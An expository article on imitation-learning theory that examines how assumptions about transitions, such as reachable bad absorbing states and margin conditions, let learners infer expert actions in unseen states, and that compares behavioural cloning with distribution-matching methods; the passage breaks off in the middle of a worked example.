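# When expert actions lead to expert-like states: assumptions about transitions in imitation-learning theory

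## Why do demonstrations alone not show what to do in an unseen state?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of an expert. Engineers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a score for it. For example, nobody has a formula that correctly scores every moment of a drive, and a system that maximises a poor formula drives poorly. Learning from recordings of a good driver removes the need for a formula. But any finite set of recordings leaves out some situations, and the trained system will eventually meet one of them and have to act.

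Without extra knowledge of the environment, demonstrations do not determine the right action in an unseen state, and in the worst case the loss from guessing grows with the square of the episode's length. Theorists therefore make assumptions about the environment. A number of theorems show that the system can still find the expert's action in an unseen state if, roughly, that action leads to states the expert visits and the other actions lead away from them, at least some of the time. Whether this assumption is mild or implausible depends on the details.

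### The setting

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. The first state comes from a distribution ρ. At step h the learner sees the current state s, picks an action a, earns a reward r_h(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to the next state s' with probability P_h(s'|s,a). These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions.

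A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The policy, the transitions and the rewards may all differ from step to step. Because the expert's policy may change, we can't infer its action in state s at step 4 from a recording of its action in s at step 3. We therefore call a state unseen at a given step if no demonstration visits it at that step.

The value J(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under π. The expert follows a deterministic policy π^E, which takes one fixed action for each state and step. The learner is given N independent trajectories, each a list of H states and the expert's actions in them. It aims for a small imitation gap, J(π^E) − J(π), which is at most H. Because the trajectories do not include rewards and the learner does not know the reward function, a guarantee has to hold for every reward function with values between 0 and 1.

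### Copy what is there, guess the rest

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, asked how small the best method can keep the gap on the worst MDP in this setting. The natural candidate is behavioural cloning (BC), which treats imitation as supervised learning with the state as input and the expert's action as label. With finitely many states, BC amounts to a lookup table. If a recording passes through state s at step h, BC copies the action recorded there. Otherwise it guesses, for instance by choosing uniformly among all actions.

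More refined statistical methods, such as maximum likelihood, do not improve the guess about the expert's action in an unseen state. The probability of a trajectory depends on the expert's choices only in the states it visits, so all deterministic policies that match the recorded actions give the demonstrations the same likelihood, whatever they do elsewhere.

The missing mass, the probability of landing in a state that the recordings do not contain, measures how often BC has to guess. If the expert is in state s at step h with probability p, all N recordings miss that state at that step with probability (1−p)^N, so it adds p(1−p)^N to the expected missing mass at step h. Common states add little because the recordings nearly always contain them, and extremely rare states add little because the expert seldom visits them. The contribution is largest when p = 1/(N+1), where it is still below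 4/(9N). Summed over all states, the expected missing mass at each step is therefore at most 4|S|/(9N).

The step from missing mass to lost reward uses a chain of hybrid policies. For each k from 0 to H, let π^k follow the expert for the first k steps and BC afterwards. Then π^H is the expert and π^0 is BC, and the imitation gap is the sum of the H differences J(π^k) − J(π^(k−1)). Two neighbours in the chain act alike before step k and follow the same rule after it. They can earn different rewards only if BC and the expert disagree at step k, in a state that the expert reached. The chance of that is at most the missing mass at step k, and the damage is at most the H−k+1 rewards that remain to be earned. So the expected gap is at most

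Σ_k (H−k+1) · 4|S|/(9N) = 2|S|H(H+1)/(9N),

which is of order |S|H²/N. Because no gap exceeds H, the full statement is that BC's expected gap is of order min{H, |S|H²/N} at most. An expert who randomises adds only a factor of log N to the second term.

The formula contains the square of H because a first error can happen at any of H steps and can spoil the rewards of up to H steps. This effect is usually called compounding error, since one wrong action leads to unfamiliar states where further wrong actions follow. Doubling the episode length doubles the available reward but quadruples the possible loss. With 1,000 states and a million recordings, the formula allows a loss of about 2.2 points in a 100-step episode and about 8.9 points in a 200-step episode.

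An upper bound of this kind could reflect a weakness of BC or of the proof. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that a learner who errs with probability ε per step loses at most about H²ε, and they gave an MDP on which a learner with that error rate does lose that much. But Rajaraman and colleagues point out that BC solves that MDP perfectly after a single recording. The example therefore showed that errors can compound, but left open whether a learner with N recordings must make them.

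### An MDP on which nothing beats guessing

To settle this, Rajaraman and colleagues built an MDP in which a learner cannot avoid errors and cannot repair them.

One state, b, is bad, and no episode starts there. Of the |S|−1 good states, |S|−2 are light, meaning that ρ gives each of them probability ζ = 1/(N+1). The remaining good state is heavy and has the rest of the probability, 1 − (|S|−2)ζ. The construction uses this value of ζ because, by the calculation above, it is the probability at which a state adds most to the missing mass.

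Then pick the expert. For every good state and every step, draw one action uniformly at random and make it the expert's.

The transitions depend on that draw. In a good state, the expert's action earns 1, and the next state is a fresh draw from ρ. Any other action earns 0 and leads to b with certainty. In b, every action earns 0 and leads back to b, so the state is absorbing. (Later theory calls an MDP of this type one with reachable bad absorbing states, or an RBAS MDP.)

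The expert earns 1 at every step, H in total, and never visits b. No policy can earn more, so the expert is optimal, but knowing this does not help the learner decide what to do in b.

If a learner has only N recordings, a given light state is absent from all of them at a given step with probability (1−ζ)^N, which is at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent. The expected missing mass at each step is therefore at least (|S|−2)/(e(N+1)), whatever method the learner uses. In one of these unrecorded states, the learner has no expert action to copy. It also has no information about what the actions do there, because the recordings contain only the expert's own moves. The expert's action in that state was an independent uniform draw, so each of the |A| actions is still equally likely to be the right one given the recordings. Whatever the learner picks is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|, which is at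 least one half.

The proof averages over the random draw of the expert, so it applies even to a learner that knows the construction above. In an unseen state, such a learner knows that exactly one action is safe and that all the others lead to b, but it doesn't know which action is safe.

As long as the learner survives, its states are independent draws from ρ, so the chance that it meets an unrecorded state in the first half of the episode is of order min{1, |S|H/N}. If it then guesses wrong, it loses at least about H/2 in reward. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of order min{H, |S|H²/N}, which matches the upper bound for BC. In the worst case, therefore, no method that has only the recordings can beat BC by more than a constant factor.

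For example, suppose there are twelve states, two actions and 99 recordings, so that ten light states have probability 0.01 each and the heavy one has 0.9. At each step, about 3.7 per cent of the draws land in an unrecorded state, where half the guesses are wrong. BC loses on average about 18 of 50 points over 50 steps, and about 55 of 100 over 100 steps.

The lower bound means that for each N there is some MDP this hard. The MDP is chosen to fit N, so the bound doesn't describe how loss falls with more data on any particular task. In the same example, if the light states keep their probability of 0.01 while the number of recordings grows from 99 to 999, the expected loss over 100 steps drops to roughly a hundredth of a point, a much faster decrease than 1/N.

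Rajaraman and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when the learner can query the expert at every state it visits during N episodes. This setting covers DAgger, a 2011 method in which the learner acts in the environment and the expert labels the states it reaches. On this MDP, any departure from the expert's action leads to b, where further queries give no useful information. The learner therefore gains the most information by following the expert throughout, which yields N ordinary demonstrations.

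The construction fails when recordings are scarce. If there are more than N+1 light states and each has probability 1/(N+1), their probabilities add up to more than one and the heavy state's probability is negative. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026), a robot-planning paper whose appendix adapts this kind of proof, identifies the problem in a similar construction with |S|−1 light states, in which every state is absorbing. That construction's distribution breaks down when N < |S|−2, where N is the average number of recordings per task because the setting has many tasks. The paper fixes this by setting each light state's probability to ζ = min{1/(N+1), 1/(|S|−1)}.

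The MDP with the bad state has one fewer light state, so the problem arises when N < |S|−3, and the cap becomes 1/(|S|−2). The expected missing mass is then at least 1/e at every step, so on average a learner makes a mistake within the first few steps and loses nearly all the reward. The bound min{H, |S|H²/N} already gives a loss of this order for such small N. The correction changes only the distribution used in the proof, so the theorem still holds.

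### What else a learner might know

So far, the learner has had only the recorded demonstrations. What follows also covers a learner who knows the transition probabilities and another who can practise in the environment. Neither sees rewards or is allowed to consult the expert.

The known-transition learner has P and ρ exactly, which makes the MDP with the bad state almost trivial. In an unrecorded light state, at any step before the last, one action leads to a fresh draw from ρ and all the others lead to b. The recordings are full of states drawn from ρ and never contain b, so the learner correctly takes the action that leads to ρ. It still has to guess at the last step, where no next state follows, but a wrong guess there loses only one point.

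The recordings alone do not justify that inference. If no recording passes through s at step h, then none shows what the expert did next from there. An expert who always moved from s to b at that step could have left the same recordings. The learner succeeds because the expert never goes to b in this MDP, so its success depends partly on a tacit assumption about where the expert's actions lead.

There are also MDPs in which knowing P does not help. In the second construction of Rajaraman and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues adapted, the episode stays in its first state whatever the learner does, and only the expert's action earns a reward. Because all actions have the same effect on the state, P gives the learner no basis for choosing between them. With probability of order |S|/N, the learner starts in a state missing from the demonstrations and has to guess for the whole episode, which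 leads to a gap of order |S|H/N. This gap is a factor of H smaller than the worst case for learning from demonstrations alone, which occurs in a different MDP.

The learner who practises falls between the other two. It can try an action in an unrecorded state and watch where it leads, provided that it can get there. In the MDP with the bad state, testing one action in a given light state at step h requires the learner to avoid the bad state until step h and then draw that light state, which happens about once in N+1 tries. With unlimited practice it would learn P and become a known-transition learner. With a fairly good estimate of P it can come close, since the guarantee of the method described next degrades gradually when the transitions are slightly off. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues left open how much a fixed amount of practice helps.

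### MIMIC-MD

Rajaraman and colleagues also gave the first proof that knowing the dynamics helps in every finite MDP, with no further assumption on its structure. Their method, MIMIC-MD (MD stands for minimum distance), splits the recordings at random into two halves, D1 and D2, and considers only policies that copy the expert wherever D1 contains the expert's action. Such a policy behaves exactly like the expert as long as it stays among the states of D1, so the entire gap between its performance and the expert's comes from episodes that visit a state missing from D1.

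For episodes that pass through a missing state, MIMIC-MD compares a candidate policy with the expert. The comparison uses the probability, for each state s, action a and step h, that an episode has passed through a missing state by step h and takes action a in state s at that step. The learner can compute this probability for the candidate policy because it knows P. It cannot do so for the expert, whose actions in the missing states are unknown, but it can count how often the event occurs in D2. MIMIC-MD then picks the policy whose probabilities are closest to those frequencies, measured by the sum of absolute differences. This fills in the unknown actions so that later states and actions occur about as often as they do under the expert. Adversarial imitation learning uses a similar idea, but it matches the whole distribution of states and actions and does not require the policy to copy the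 expert's demonstrated actions.

When the expert is deterministic, the expected gap of MIMIC-MD is at most of order

min{H, H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N}.

The last term has H^(3/2) in place of BC's H². The improvement comes from matching only the small share of episodes that have met a missing state. Estimating a distribution over |S| outcomes from N samples gives an error of about √(|S|/N). Doing this at every step gives a total of H√(|S|/N), which is linear in H but shrinks slowly as N grows. If the outcomes have total probability m instead of 1, the error is only about √(m|S|/N). Episodes that have met a missing state by step h have total probability of order |S|h/N, so the error at step h is of order |S|√h/N, and the sum over all steps is of order |S|H^(3/2)/N.

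The method has to minimise over polynomials of degree H, which in general nobody can do efficiently, and the best known lower bound for known transitions was still |S|H/N. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the problem as a convex program that can be solved in time polynomial in |S|, |A| and H. It also shows that the upper bound already had the right dependence on H, because once an MDP may have three or more states, no method can guarantee a gap below order H^(3/2)/N, even when P is known. With only two states, MIMIC-MD does better, at order H log H/N.

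The illustration uses four states. Most episodes stay in state 1, and at each step an episode is in state 2 with probability about 1/N. State 2 offers two actions. One leads to state 3, which gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other leads to state 4, which gives no reward. The expert's choice in state 2 varies from step to step like a series of coin flips. A constant fraction of these choices never appear in N demonstrations, and each missing choice shifts the probability of ending up in state 3 by about 1/N. Some of these shifts cancel, so after h steps the uncertainty about how often the expert is in state 3 is of order √h/N. Summing this over an episode of H steps gives H^(3/2)/N.

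A learner with the exact transitions can predict where both actions in state 2 lead. But it cannot tell which one the expert took at a step the demonstrations missed, because the expert visits both state 3 and state 4. In the MDP with the bad state, by contrast, every wrong action leads to a state the expert never visits.

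## What exactly do the assumptions say about transitions?

Stating this contrast as an assumption requires defining the set of states the expert can visit. Let d_h(s) be the probability that the expert is in state s at step h. The expert-reachable set G_h is the set of states with d_h(s) > 0. A state can be in G_h even if no recording shows the expert there at step h. In the four-state MDP, G_h soon contains both state 3 and state 4, so neither action in state 2 takes the learner out of the set. In the MDP with the bad state, G_h never contains b.

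### What follows from the definition alone

Suppose the expert can be in s at step h, and its action there leads to s' with positive probability. Then the expert can be in s' at step h+1, because

d_{h+1}(s') ≥ d_h(s) · P_h(s'|s, π^E_h(s)) > 0.

P_h(G_{h+1}|s,a) denotes the total probability that action a leads from s into G_{h+1}. For the expert's action in any state of G_h, this probability is 1 in every MDP and for every expert, competent or not. So "the expert's action leads to expert-reachable states" is not an assumption about the environment, although it is easy to read as one.

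It also doesn't help the learner. Suppose again that the expert moves from one light state to b at step h. Then b belongs to G_{h+1}, so every action in that light state, including the wrong ones, leads into the set with probability 1. The original case differs from this one only in what the wrong actions do. To reveal the expert's action, an assumption must therefore restrict either what other actions do in expert-reachable states or what the expert's action does outside the set, where nothing follows from the definition.

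A state can be missing from the recordings because chance left it out or because the expert never goes there. More recordings will eventually include the states missed by chance, but no number of them can show what the expert would do in states it never visits. However, a learner that takes the expert's action throughout G_1, …, G_H never leaves these sets and earns exactly the same reward as the expert, so its behaviour elsewhere matters only if it has already made a mistake.

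Some theorems avoid the problem by assuming that the expert visits every state. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024), which studies several agents that follow an expert coordinator, assumes that the expert visits each state with probability at least β, for some β > 0. With unlimited recordings, the expert's advice would then be known in every state. But if this coverage holds at every step, the expert-reachable set is the whole state space and no action can leave it. A theorist who wants to recognise wrong actions because they leave the set therefore has to assume that coverage is incomplete.

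### The assumption of reachable bad absorbing states

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, wanted to explain why some methods can imitate a simulated running or hopping robot from a single demonstration. They based their assumption on the fact that a wrong action in these tasks makes the robot fall, after which it earns no reward. They say the video games Pong and Breakout are similar because a wrong action ends the game.

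Their assumption concerns an MDP together with an expert policy, and it has five clauses.

1. The states divide into good states and bad states, with no overlap. This only supplies the names that the other clauses use.
2. In a good state, the expert's action a¹ earns 1 and every other action earns 0. In a bad state, every action earns 0. The clause fixes what a mistake costs and plays no part in working out which action the expert takes.
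3. In a good state, a¹ can lead to any good state: P_h(s'|s,a¹) > 0 for all good s and s' and every step h. Because of this, even a single recorded good state provides evidence about what to do in every good state one step earlier.
4. In a good state, no other action can lead to a good state: P_h(s'|s,a) = 0 for all good s and s', every h and every a ≠ a¹. Since the probabilities of the next states add up to 1, a wrong action leads to a bad state with certainty. This is the clause that separates right actions from wrong ones.
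5. From a bad state, every action leads to a bad state with probability 1. A mistake is therefore permanent and costs all the rewards that remain.

Xu and colleagues call an MDP that satisfies these clauses an RBAS MDP. They use one symbol for the expert's action everywhere as shorthand, and note that the results carry over when the action differs between good states. The problem is interesting only if the action can differ, because a learner who knew that the expert always takes the same action would need to see it only once.

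Read literally, the clause about a¹ makes the probability of reaching each good state positive but doesn't require these probabilities to add up to 1, so a¹ could sometimes lead to a bad state. Xu and colleagues exclude this in their proofs, where they take it as given that the expert never visits a bad state. The exclusion matters because if a¹ led to b with probability 0.01, b would be expert-reachable from the second step on, and no action would ever leave the expert-reachable set. With the exclusion, and with every episode starting in a good state, the expert-reachable set from step 2 onwards is exactly the set of good states.

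Xu and colleagues say their analysis easily extends to cases where several actions keep the learner among the good states and the expert may choose randomly between them, as long as the reward depends only on the state. The learner then can't identify which of these actions the expert prefers, but this doesn't matter if all good states earn the same reward.

The smallest example has two good states, s¹ and s², one bad state, b, and two actions. Each episode lasts two steps and starts in s¹ or s² with probability 1/2 each. In either good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to s¹ or s² with probability 1/2 each. The other action earns nothing and leads to b, where the learner stays.

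Suppose two recordings both start in s¹, and at step 2 one is still in s¹ while the other is in s². Neither recording shows what to do in s² at step 1, so BC chooses between the two actions there with equal probability. It starts in s² half the time, guesses wrong in half of those cases and loses both points when it does, so its expected loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. A learner who knows the transitions can do better, because one action in s² leads to b, which neither recording contains, and the other leads to s¹ or s², both of which occur at step 2 of the recordings.

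Xu and colleagues point out that the lower-bound MDP of Rajaraman and colleagues, the worst case for a learner with only recordings, is itself an RBAS MDP. Its heavy and light states are the good states, and ρ gives each of them a positive probability. So in the worst case over RBAS MDPs, BC's gap is still of order min{H, |S|H²/N}. The assumption doesn't help a learner who cannot tell where actions lead. It describes the most dangerous kind of environment for such a learner, because the wrong actions that are easiest to rule out with P also lose the most reward when a learner takes them without knowing P.

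A year earlier, Xu, Li and Yu (2021) used the same MDP, under the name Reset Cliff, in *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*. They also explain the role of the absorbing bad state b. If a policy visits a good state at step 50, it must have taken the expert's action at all 49 earlier steps, since a single wrong action would have trapped it in b. A good state in the recordings therefore provides information about every earlier decision. If b allowed a return, a policy could make a mistake at step 10 and still be in a good state at step 50.

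### How far can the assumption be weakened?

The five clauses are stricter than the basic idea, which is only that the expert's action keeps the system in states the expert visits and that other actions tend not to. The clauses could be weakened in several natural ways, but what Xu and colleagues prove about RBAS MDPs does not automatically extend to the weaker versions.

The mildest change keeps the restriction on wrong actions and drops the rest. Call it the always-leave form: for every step h before the last, every s in G_h and every action a other than the expert's,

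P_h(G_{h+1}|s,a) = 0.

This form has no condition on rewards, no absorbing state and no requirement that good states connect to one another. It covers harmless delays as well as falls, since leaving the expert-reachable set can be harmless. Suppose an expert walks down a corridor at one cell per step, so that it is in cell h at step h. A learner that stands still for one step is in a cell the expert has just left. The learner is then outside the expert-reachable set, because the expert is never in that cell at that step.

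In most environments, though, a wrong action does not always have visible consequences. A badly timed push might topple a robot three times in ten and otherwise leave it standing in a position the expert could also have been in. The margin μ measures this. It is the least probability with which a wrong action, taken in an expert-reachable state, leaves the expert-reachable set:

μ = min {1 − P_h(G_{h+1}|s,a) : h < H, s ∈ G_h, a ≠ π^E_h(s)}.

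The always-leave form means μ = 1. The margin form requires only that μ be at least some stated number, such as 0.3. If a learner takes k wrong actions in expert-reachable states, the chance that it stays inside the set every time is then at most (1−μ)^k. With μ = 0.3, that chance is up to 70 per cent for one wrong action and less than 3 per cent for ten.

Weaker still, it seems, is the requirement that the expert's action merely have a higher probability of reaching expert-reachable states than any other action has:

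P_h(G_{h+1}|s,π^E_h(s)) > P_h(G_{h+1}|s,a).

For states in G_h, however, the left-hand side is always 1, so the inequality means that each wrong action has a positive probability of leading out of the set. An MDP with finitely many states, actions and steps has finitely many such probabilities, and the smallest of them is positive, so μ > 0. The higher-probability form is therefore equivalent to the margin form in a single MDP, although it doesn't specify the size of the margin. The two forms differ when a theorem has to hold for a family of MDPs, because the margin could be 0.3 in one MDP and one in a million in another, and no single bound that depends on μ would be useful for both.

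A comparison of probabilities becomes a meaningfully different condition only if "good" means something other than "expert-reachable", such as "in the region where the expert spends most of its time". *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) contains an MDP of this kind with two states, x₀ and x₁. In x₁, every action leads back to x₀ with the same fixed probability. In x₀, every action except a* leads to x₁ with that same probability, and a* is slightly more likely to stay in x₀.

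Suppose ordinary actions switch states with probability 0.10 and a* leaves x₀ with probability 0.08. An expert who always plays a* then spends about 56 per cent of its time in x₀ in the long run, and one who always plays some other action spends 50 per cent. Both experts visit both states, so the margin is zero. The choice of action affects only how often each state occurs, so the learner needs enough data to distinguish 56 per cent from 50.

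The MDP is a deliberately hard case used to prove a lower bound, not a general assumption about environments. It comes with two experts. One always plays a*, and the other faces the same transitions but always plays a different action, so the second expert's action is not the one most likely to reach x₀. The transitions alone therefore can't show whether the higher-probability condition holds, because it also depends on what the expert is trying to do.

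### Outside the expert's territory

All of these forms concern states the expert could be in. One could instead make an assumption about the remaining states, namely that the expert's action is the likeliest to lead back. For every state s outside G_h and every action a other than the expert's, this return form requires

P_h(G_{h+1}|s,π^E_h(s)) > P_h(G_{h+1}|s,a).

Here π^E_h(s) is what the expert would do if it were placed in s. The formula looks the same as before, but the left-hand side is no longer 1 by definition, so the condition is now a substantive assumption. Ordinary demonstrations cannot confirm it, because they contain no such states.

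The strict inequality cannot hold in an absorbing bad state, because every action there, including the expert's, has probability zero of leading back. Replacing ">" with "≥" makes the condition true, but all actions then tie, so the condition doesn't help the learner. The strict return form therefore conflicts with the RBAS assumption in any MDP that has an absorbing bad state outside the expert's reach. It is a separate claim about different states, rather than a weaker version of the RBAS assumption.

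Return is often possible from some states but not from others. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) uses an MDP with both an absorbing failure state and a recoverable one. A strict return condition must exclude the absorbing state, and it also fails wherever returning takes more than one step. If a car needs two moves to get back to its route, every first move has zero probability of reaching the route immediately, so comparing these probabilities doesn't rank the right move above the others. A usable version would compare the probabilities of returning within some number of steps, assuming that the expert chooses every action after the first.

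According to Rajaraman and colleagues, a learner that knows the transitions can choose better in states the demonstrations don't show, and it can correct its mistakes. In an RBAS MDP only the first advantage is available, since nothing the learner does in a bad state makes a difference. To correct mistakes, the learner needs some idea of what counts as a correction, which an assumption like the return form would supply.

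Without such an assumption, the recordings may contain no information about what to do once the learner has strayed. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) builds a family of MDPs in which this happens, using the starting distribution of Rajaraman and colleagues and adding states that the expert always bypasses. In some member of the family, a learner that starts in an unrecorded light state reaches one of these added states with probability at least one half. The best action there depends on a hidden parameter of the reward. The recordings look the same whatever its value, because the expert never visits these states and the learner does not observe rewards. In this family, a learner needs on the order of |S|/ε recordings to get an expected loss below ε.

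### The simplest inference rule

Where wrong actions always leave the expert-reachable set, a learner with known transitions hardly needs an algorithm. Let R_h be the set of states that occur at step h in the recordings. The learner does not know G_h, but R_h is a part of it that it can see. In a recorded state, it copies the expert. In an unrecorded state s at step h, it gives each action the score

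Σ_{s' ∈ R_{h+1}} P_h(s'|s,a),

which is the probability that the action leads to a recorded state, and picks the action with the highest score. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) applies a related test to imperfect recordings, keeping an action if the state that results from it looks like one of the expert's.

In an RBAS MDP, even a single recording is enough for the rule to find the expert's action in every good state at every step before the last. The recording contains a good state at step h+1. The expert's action reaches that state with positive probability, so its score is above zero. Every other action leads to a bad state, which no recording contains, so its score is zero.

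Xu and colleagues ran experiments on an RBAS MDP with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. With one recording, R_{h+1} contains a single state. If all good states are equally likely after each expert action, the expert's action leads to that state with probability 1/19, so it scores about 0.053, while the other action scores 0. The expert's action scores low because it usually leads to a good state that is not in the recording. But the rule depends only on which score is higher, and it applies again in the next state, whether or not that state was recorded.

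On the same MDP, by contrast, BC is in an unrecorded state with probability 18/19 at each step, where it guesses wrong half the time, so it survives a step with probability 10/19. The expected number of points it collects is 10/19 + (10/19)² + …, which is about 1.1 for any long episode. Over 1,000 steps its imitation gap should therefore be about 998.9. Xu and colleagues measured an average of 998.87 over 20 runs.

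With the scoring rule, the learner still has to guess at the last step. In this example it loses 18/19 × 1/2, or about 0.47 points, however long the episode is. In general, the learner reaches the last step with the same distribution over states as the expert and can err only in a state that the recordings miss. Its expected gap is therefore at most the expected missing mass at that step. This gives a bound of min{1, 4|S|/(9N)}, which does not depend on the horizon. In the earlier example with twelve states and 99 recordings, BC loses about 55 of 100 points and the scoring rule loses about 0.02.

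This argument assumes only that wrong actions lead out of the expert-reachable set at the next step and that the expert's action has some chance of reaching a recorded state. The one-step rule therefore works without the clause that bad states are absorbing. Absorption explains why BC's mistakes are so damaging, and it lets a later recorded state count as evidence about much earlier choices.

The rule needs fairly accurate transition probabilities. With scores of 1/19 and 0, it still picks the right action if the learner's estimate of each score is off by less than 1/38. With 1,000 equally likely good states and one recording, that tolerance shrinks to 1/2000. More recordings also help here, since ten recorded states at the next step would raise the expert's score tenfold.

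The rule is more fragile when the margin is below 1. A wrong action that sometimes stays in the expert-reachable set may happen to put more of its probability on recorded states. It can then score higher than the expert's action, which spreads its probability over many states that the recordings miss. The score also does not depend on how often a state occurs, so a state that appears once in a thousand recordings counts as much as one that appears in nearly all of them. Distribution matching, the approach of adversarial imitation learning, uses these frequencies, and it accounts for all later steps together instead of only the next one.

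## What breaks when the assumption is weakened or dropped?

Xu and colleagues analyse a distribution-matching method called TV-AIL (total-variation adversarial imitation learning) for a learner that knows the transitions. A policy's state-action distribution d_h(s,a) is the probability that it is in state s and takes action a at step h. TV-AIL picks the policy whose state-action distribution has the smallest total absolute difference, or matching loss, from the recorded frequencies. Xu and colleagues prove that on an RBAS MDP it loses at most about one point, however long the episode is. This guarantee depends on wrong actions having visible consequences. If actions don't affect the next state, TV-AIL can lose points at every step. If wrong actions only occasionally affect the next state, it can even pick them over the right ones.

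### Actions that don't affect the next state

Xu and colleagues study the extreme case, which they call MDPs with isolated absorbing states. Every action always returns the agent to its current state, so an episode spends all H steps in the state where it started, as in the second lower-bound construction of Rajaraman and colleagues. The expert's action a¹ earns 1 and every other action earns 0. No action takes the agent out of the expert-reachable set, so the margin is zero.

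Every policy is in state s at step h with probability ρ(s), and its state-action distribution is d_h(s,a) = ρ(s)π_h(a|s). If f_h(s) is the share of recordings that are in s at step h, TV-AIL minimises

Σ_h Σ_s [ |ρ(s)π_h(a¹|s) − f_h(s)| + ρ(s)(1 − π_h(a¹|s)) ].

The policy for step h appears only in the terms for step h, so the problem splits into H separate problems. Here, a mistake at step 10 changes nothing after that step, whereas in an RBAS MDP it puts probability on a bad state at step 11 and every later step, which raises the matching loss.

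Each separate problem can have many solutions. Let x be the probability of the expert's action in s. While ρ(s)x is below f_h(s), raising x lowers the loss. Once ρ(s)x reaches f_h(s), raising x further leaves the loss unchanged, because it adds as much to the first term as it takes from the second. So if s occurs in the recordings with frequency at least ρ(s), the only solution is x = 1. If s occurs less often, every x from f_h(s)/ρ(s) to 1 is equally good.

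Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a one-step example that has two states, each with probability 0.5, and ten recordings, of which four start in s¹ and six in s². A policy that always takes the expert's action differs from the recorded frequencies by 0.1 in each state, or 0.2 in total. A second policy takes the wrong action in s¹ one time in five. Its overall probability of being in s¹ and taking the expert's action is 0.4, which matches the recordings. It differs by 0.1 on the wrong action in s¹ and by 0.1 in s², so its total is also 0.2. TV-AIL cannot distinguish the two policies, although the second loses 0.1 points on average. BC loses nothing, because it copies the right action in s¹ from the four recordings that show it.

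In a longer episode, each recording stays in its starting state, so the same 4/6 split and the same tie recur at every step. A policy that resolves every tie badly loses 10 points over 100 steps. Averaged over all the ways ten recordings can split, the worst tied policy loses about 12 points, and a random choice among the tied policies loses about 6. BC has to guess only if all ten recordings start in the same state, so its average loss is only about 0.05. With 1,000 recordings, the worst tied policy loses about 1.3 points, so a hundred times as much data reduces its loss only about tenfold.

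For this class of MDPs, Xu and colleagues prove that the worst tied policy has an expected gap of exactly half the expected sampling error, summed over all steps. The sampling error at one step is the total absolute difference between the recorded frequencies and the true probabilities. For the least favourable starting distribution it is of order √(|S|/N) when there are more recordings than states, and a constant when there are fewer. It follows that if TV-AIL breaks ties uniformly at random, some MDP in the class gives it a gap of order

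min{H, H√(|S|/N)}.

TV-AIL's gap is at most of this order on any finite MDP. The expert's policy is a candidate, so the chosen policy is at least as close to the recorded frequencies as the expert's is. The chosen policy's true distribution is therefore within twice the sampling error of the expert's. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the gap is at most twice the sampling error summed over the steps.

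Part of this loss is unavoidable, because every learner has to guess in states that the recordings miss. The rest comes from the ties, and a learner can avoid it by copying the expert in recorded states, as Rajaraman and colleagues' MIMIC-MD does. On isolated absorbing states, this rule makes matching about as good as BC, though its loss still grows in proportion to H.

Xu and colleagues expect the failure to be rare in practice, since few tasks consist of isolated absorbing states. But a tie can also arise in other tasks, wherever two actions earn different rewards but have the same effect on later states. For example, signalling before a turn is better driving than not signalling, but it may have little effect on where the car goes next.

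### Where cloning needs less data

In 2021, Xu and colleagues used such an MDP to address a conflict between theory and experiment. To bring the gap below ε, the known guarantees required on the order of H²|S|/ε recordings for BC and H²|S|/ε² for established matching methods. BC therefore had the better guarantee for any ε below one point, but matching usually performed better in experiments. Either the analysis of matching was too pessimistic or the methods needed more data on some MDPs.

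They tested BC and three matching methods (FEM, GTAL and OAL) on two MDPs. The first had isolated absorbing states, each equally likely to be the starting state. The matching methods' gaps shrank roughly as 1/√N there, so halving the gap took four times as many recordings, while BC's gap shrank much faster. The second was the RBAS MDP they call Reset Cliff, where all the gaps shrank roughly as 1/N and the matching methods did better than BC.

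So the bound for matching is accurate on its own hard cases, but these differ from the hard cases for BC. BC does badly when one mistake ruins the rest of the episode, while matching does badly when mistakes don't affect later states and the recorded frequencies are inaccurate. Comparing the two worst-case bounds therefore doesn't show which method is better for a particular task.

Xu and colleagues also proposed a matching method, TAIL, that reduces the sampling error and needs no assumption about wrong actions. Like MIMIC-MD, it splits the recordings into two halves. If the first half shows the expert's action in every state along a trajectory, TAIL calculates that trajectory's probability from the known transitions. It estimates the probabilities of the remaining trajectories from their frequencies in the second half. In the example with the 4/6 split, if the first half contains both states,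 the target becomes 0.5 for each state, and the only solution is to take the expert's action in both. On the MDP with isolated absorbing states, TAIL's gap fell substantially faster than those of the three older methods. Its guarantee matches MIMIC-MD's up to logarithmic factors.

Another option is to assume something about the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues show that without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve a gap of order √H/N with high probability, even when it knows the transitions. They also show that assuming that the expert is optimal can help a learner that knows the transitions. This assumption doesn't help a learner that has only recordings.

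A similar trade-off appears outside finite MDPs. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares BC with a matching method that learns a model of the environment. When the expert is deterministic, BC needs on the order of 1/ε recordings, while the matching method's general guarantee requires on the order of 1/ε². That guarantee improves to 1/ε when the system is deterministic. Each rate is multiplied by a measure of how many possibilities the learner has to consider, which for BC are the policies the expert might follow. If the possible rewards or transitions are much more restricted than the possible policies, matching can need less data despite its slower rate.

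### A positive margin is not enough

The margin form lies between the RBAS assumption and isolated absorbing states: a wrong action takes the agent out of the expert-reachable set only some of the time. The following calculation, which does not come from a paper, changes only the wrong action in the two-step example of Xu and colleagues, which has good states s¹ and s² and bad state b.

The starting state is still s¹ or s² with probability 1/2 each, and so is the state after the expert's action. The wrong action now leads to b with probability q and to s¹ with probability 1 − q, so the margin is q. The learner knows these probabilities and has one recording, in which the state is s¹ at both steps.

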